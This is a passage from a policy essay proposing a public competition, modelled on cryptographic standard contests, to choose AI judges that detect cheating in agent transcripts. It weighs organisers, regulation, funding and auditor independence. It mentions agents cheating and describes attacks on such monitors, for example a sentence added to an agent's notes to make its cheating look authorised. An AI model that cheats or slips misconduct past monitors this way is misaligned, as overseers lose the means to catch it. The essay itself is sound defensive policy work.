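The organiser would also compare how often the judge missed cheating by each developer's models and by everyone else's. If the judge missed 15% of one developer's cases and 10% of the rest, the measured gap would exceed two standard errors about four times in five. But with five developers, a fair judge would also show a gap of more than two standard errors in favour of at least one of them about one time in nine. If the organiser finds a gap this large, it should therefore repeat the test on new transcripts and reject the judge only if the gap appears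 again.

**Rival attacks.** To break a judge, a rival would have to publish a general method for getting cheating past it, such as a sentence that an agent could add to its notes to make the cheating look authorised. One missed transcript wouldn't count, because no builder would claim to catch everything. The organiser would apply the method to 100 new transcripts of cheating. If a judge that normally catches 90% then caught fewer than half, it would be considered broken. The builder could repair the judge in month 7, but a break after that would eliminate it.

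**Expiry and re-opening.** Each selection would last 12 months, or less if somebody published a working attack or an underlying model became unavailable. Because the full contest takes 15 months, later contests would have to be shorter to produce replacements on time. The organiser could reuse the rules and software, start a six-month round halfway through each 12-month term, and compare the current judges with new entries on new transcripts. If none of them met the thresholds, the organiser should select none.

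## Who could run the selection, and would developers accept the result?

An organiser would need to be independent enough to reject a powerful company's entry and expert enough to understand attacks on the entries. It would also need money for testing and some standing outside its own country. Each likely organiser lacks at least one of these.

### The likely organisers

NIST has the best record of running such competitions, since it ran the ones that produced AES and SHA-3. It also tests AI models on hidden data in its AITE programme, which is open to anyone who accepts the rules. But much of its expertise in AI safety is in CAISI, a specialist centre now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

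That centre would struggle to run a contest now. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired a director in April and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its leaders were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials there.

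Being closer to the president would be a bad position for an organiser, even if it brought the centre more money and attention, as some people think it could. This is because outsiders could check NIST's choice of SHA-3 only by reading its long public reports. A bill to write the centre into law passed a House committee in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill could make the centre's future more secure, but it wouldn't necessarily protect its judgments from political pressure.

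The centre also has ties to tool builders. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks, through a partnership with the centre (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). If Scale entered a contest, the centre would be judging its own partner.

NIST may not want a single winner. In August it published a draft method that helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A custom evaluation still needs parts, such as a judge that reads transcripts, so NIST could run a contest to choose them.

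The UK AI Security Institute has more money and more recent publications, but it would be scoring rivals to its own evaluation tool, Inspect. The conflict of interest would be worst in a contest for transcript-reading judges, the most useful kind of contest, because the institute has also worked on Inspect Scout, which reads and judges transcripts. It could keep Scout out of the contest, or let another body score Scout as a baseline that entries had to beat.

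| Other organiser | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| International network of government institutes | No single government would decide | Would have to borrow money and staff from its members; China was not a founding member |
| MLCommons, an industry consortium | Its speed tests for AI hardware show that it can get competitors to agree on rules | Its members include AI developers, and it has its own safety test, AILuminate |
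| ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies | American and Chinese experts both take part | They need broad agreement, so a standard often takes years |
| An academic group | Can recruit respected researchers and need not have a product of its own | Little money, and no power to make anyone use the result |

The government network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, has published a list of key practices and open questions on measurement, according to NIST. An organiser could use the list when drafting scoring rules. Araujo and colleagues reported in 2024 that critics have worried that the government institutes duplicate the work of standards bodies. A contest run by the institutes and standards bodies together could make the duplication worse.

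Standards committees can fail in the same way as a government agency. The X9 committee learned about the possible trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG and still recommended the NSA's constants.

### A competition without a government

Cryptographers have shown that they can run a competition themselves. In 2013 a group of cryptographers and other security specialists, including the BLAKE designer Jean-Philippe Aumasson, announced the Password Hashing Competition, which they modelled on the AES and SHA-3 competitions.

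A well-run website stores a digest of each password instead of the password. A thief who steals the digests has to guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. With a fast hash function, a thief making 10 billion guesses a second could try every password of eight lower-case letters in about 21 seconds. If each guess took a tenth of a second, 1,000 processors would need about eight months for the same search. The organisers therefore wanted functions designed to use a lot of computing resources, such as memory.

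The organisers received 24 entries, named nine finalists and chose Argon2 in July 2015, with special recognition for four other designs. This took roughly half as long as the SHA-3 competition. They were in contact with NIST and hoped to influence its recommendations, but for years NIST's guidance on turning passwords into keys still specified an older function, PBKDF2. Argon2 spread anyway, because programmers added it to common software libraries and security specialists recommended it.

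A new password-hashing function can spread voluntarily because a website can switch without asking anyone. Nobody else has to compute the same digest, and the website gets the extra protection immediately. With AI safety tools, switching alone can put a developer at a disadvantage. Suppose a developer's own judge finds misconduct in 2% of its model's transcripts, and a stricter judge chosen by an academic group finds it in 5%. If only that developer switches, its model will look worse than a rival's model that behaves identically but is still rated at 2% by the rival's own judge. An academic group could probably choose a good judge, but developers would have less reason to use it the more misconduct they had to hide.

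### What could make developers use the winner

Companies follow NIST's choices partly because federal agencies must follow its standards. A company that wants to sell encryption products to those agencies has to use approved functions, and it is usually cheaper to sell the same product to everybody else. Even so, SHA-3 did not replace SHA-2 after NIST approved it, and agencies could keep using SHA-2. For AI tools, government purchasing, insurance, law or an agreement among developers could create the same pressure.

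A government could refuse to buy any AI model without a score from the selected judge. NIST has invited procurement specialists to comment on its draft evaluation method, so it already has buyers in mind. The threat would be weaker if agencies depended on a model whose developer refused to have it scored, and it would have little effect on models that companies use only internally.

Insurers and business customers could push developers towards outside audits even without a law, according to The Decoder's report on AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such audits. An insurer has a reason to want an accurate judge, because it loses money if a lenient one makes a dangerous model look safe. But an insurer's losses stop at the limit of the policy. If the limit is $1 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to distinguish a $2 billion disaster from a $200 billion one. Insurers also set prices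 from past claims, and there are few or none for the worst AI risks.

A regulator could require every developer to use the selected judge, so none would fall behind competitors by adopting it first. As of December 2026, the United States has no such law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

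| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards; the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

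These evaluators would all need tools. If each verification organisation picked its own, a developer might look for the organisation with the most lenient tools, so the regulator would have a reason to require them all to use the same judge. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. Hashim and colleagues call this a very long wait given the pace of AI, but it would leave just enough time for a 15-month contest.

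The European Union has gone further. The voluntary code of practice accompanying its AI Act requires developers whose models could pose "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access, and developers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. The Act doesn't explicitly require audits of developers' evaluation procedures, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). But it lets the European Commission evaluate models that could pose systemic risks, or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission could therefore use a contest's winner in its own evaluations, even if no developer had agreed to adopt it.

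Developers could also agree among themselves to use the selected judge. If only some signed, though, its scores could not show how their models compared with other developers' models.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX joined a voluntary accord with the White House in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that all six have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January. They have set no date for the auditors to finish.

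### Would developers accept it?

The leading developers increasingly accept outside checks in principle. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as converging on independent verification, though Fathom promotes that approach and may be quick to see agreement. The developers have been less willing to give up control over the checks. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor. In October, Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a leaked bill Anthropic had been circulating was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He said it could even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

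Many advocacy groups don't want the result to depend on developers' consent. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations argued that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI 2026). They asked for mandatory, independent audits.

Developers could still have selfish reasons to accept a contest. If a regulator is likely to require some common judge, each company would probably prefer one that its engineers had been free to attack over one that a rival had built and the regulator had picked privately. An organiser could also ask developers to commit before entries closed, and make the promise binding only once, say, five of the largest had signed. Developers would then be deciding before they knew whose models would fare worst under the winning judge, rather than waiting for the results and seeing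 what they had to lose.

Developers outside the United States and Europe would find the result harder to accept. Chinese companies might reasonably distrust a judge chosen by an American agency, especially an agency that has already published evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They might accept the winner more readily if they could enter the contest, attack the finalists and rerun the scoring themselves.

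### Who would pay the attackers?

Cryptographers did most of the work on SHA-3 without payment from NIST. They could publish good attacks, and many were protecting their own entries. AI researchers could publish attacks too, but those best able to fool a judge can earn a great deal working for the companies it would assess.

The US government has run many prize competitions. In *Federal Prize Competitions*, Crawford and Wulkan (2021) counted 814 from 2010 to 2020, offering about $243 million in total, or roughly $300,000 each on average. The prize money was about 0.02% of federal research spending. Of the 814 competitions, 71 concerned AI. NIST led 22 competitions, including four on AI.

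Prizes are cheap for the organiser because it normally pays only for success and entrants bear the cost of failure. But the prize fund can be a small part of the total cost. DARPA spent about $9 million on prizes for its 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, in which machines found and repaired software flaws without human help. That figure excludes the venue, the computers and a specially built network. The Defense Department later awarded contracts worth $53 million to develop and deploy the winning system, Mayhem.

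Crawford and Wulkan conclude that organisers should give promising entries a quick route to purchase or wider use, and warn that competitions can't replace sustained research funding. Both points apply to AI judges, which would need maintenance long after the competition ended. If the organiser mainly needs attackers, a prize for the best entry pays the wrong people. The organiser would have to pay attackers for reproducible attacks, and probably for their time, since an expert who spends a month on a sound judge may find nothing.

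Suppose reviewers spend 100 hours on each of 20 entries and another 800 hours on each of five finalists. That comes to 6,000 hours, or about three person-years, and at $150 an hour it would cost $900,000, which is 9% of CAISSI's annual budget. Matching the 17 person-years that IBM spent analysing DES would cost about $5.1 million, roughly half that budget. AI systems could do some of this work more cheaply, but people would still have to check their findings.

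Developers could pay through a shared fund. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests managing the fund independently, which would also help with competition law when rivals pool their money. The fund would set requirements for assessors, such as experience in attacking models and good internal security. Stein and colleagues recommend combining industry fees with public money. This suits a contest because developers could threaten to stop paying if they disliked the leading entries. Collecting their fees before entries closed would remove that threat for at least one round.

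Outside evaluators also need legal protection. At a workshop summarised by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the AI auditor Deb Raji said auditors lacked protection against retaliation. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said laws protecting security research should explicitly cover research on other AI problems, such as bias and harmful outputs. Someone testing a judge on a commercial model could lose access to it or face a legal threat, so the organiser should get written permission from participating developers before the attacks begin.

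### Other routes to independence

A critic could fairly object that a contest would solve the wrong problem. When METR studied Anthropic's research, the main obstacle for readers was redaction, not a poor tool. Even a perfect judge would not help an evaluator who can't see the transcripts. Also, six developers have promised to hire auditors long before any contest could finish.

A law requiring developers to let qualified outsiders test unreleased models and publish their conclusions would address this more directly, because evaluators would have less reason to fear losing access after criticising a company. A contest can't guarantee such access. But access alone doesn't show that an evaluator's methods work, and two evaluators with equal access could reach opposite conclusions because their judges differ.

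Who chooses the auditor may also matter more than which tool the auditor uses. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that developers currently either evaluate themselves or choose who evaluates them. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to developers and fund the system through fees from companies that opt in.

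Pollution audits provide good evidence for assigning auditors instead of letting companies choose them. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors falsely passed far fewer factories, and the factories then polluted less. The readings could be rechecked because a second inspector can measure the same chimney again. AI auditors would need a similarly reliable way to check one another, which a contest for judges would try to provide.

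Accredited laboratories could do the routine work. NIST already uses them for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that carries out encryption. A vendor pays an accredited private laboratory to test its module against a published standard, and NIST and its Canadian partner review the report before issuing a certificate. Laboratories can repeat this for hundreds of products, which a contest can't. Testing companies and Britain's national accreditation body have formed a consortium to develop similar services for AI, according to IAF.

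Dual_EC_DRBG shows the limit of this system, because the laboratories had to check only whether each module followed the standard, not whether the standard was safe. Laboratories testing AI models with a lenient judge would likewise certify unsafe models, even if they applied the judge consistently and documented their work properly. A contest could give them a better-tested judge.

A public body could build the tools itself, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Inspect. It could pay for maintenance, keep dangerous questions secret and respond to a new threat without waiting for entries. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, separately proposes a federally funded laboratory that could recruit from the same pool as industry. A public body would need a lot of people. Stein and colleagues estimate that public auditing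 of advanced AI could require hundreds of employees in a large jurisdiction. A government builder wouldn't be selling models, but it could have other interests, as the NSA did. A contest would let outsiders see which alternatives the government had rejected and why.

Leaving several tools to compete in the market would be the cheapest option, and it is roughly what happens now. New tools can appear at any time, and a flaw in one doesn't affect the others. But developers can publish whichever score looks best, and a tool builder can attract customers by making its tool lenient. An organiser could keep most of the variety by approving every judge that passed the same public tests, without ranking them. It could also apply the portfolio rule that developers must publish all the scores.
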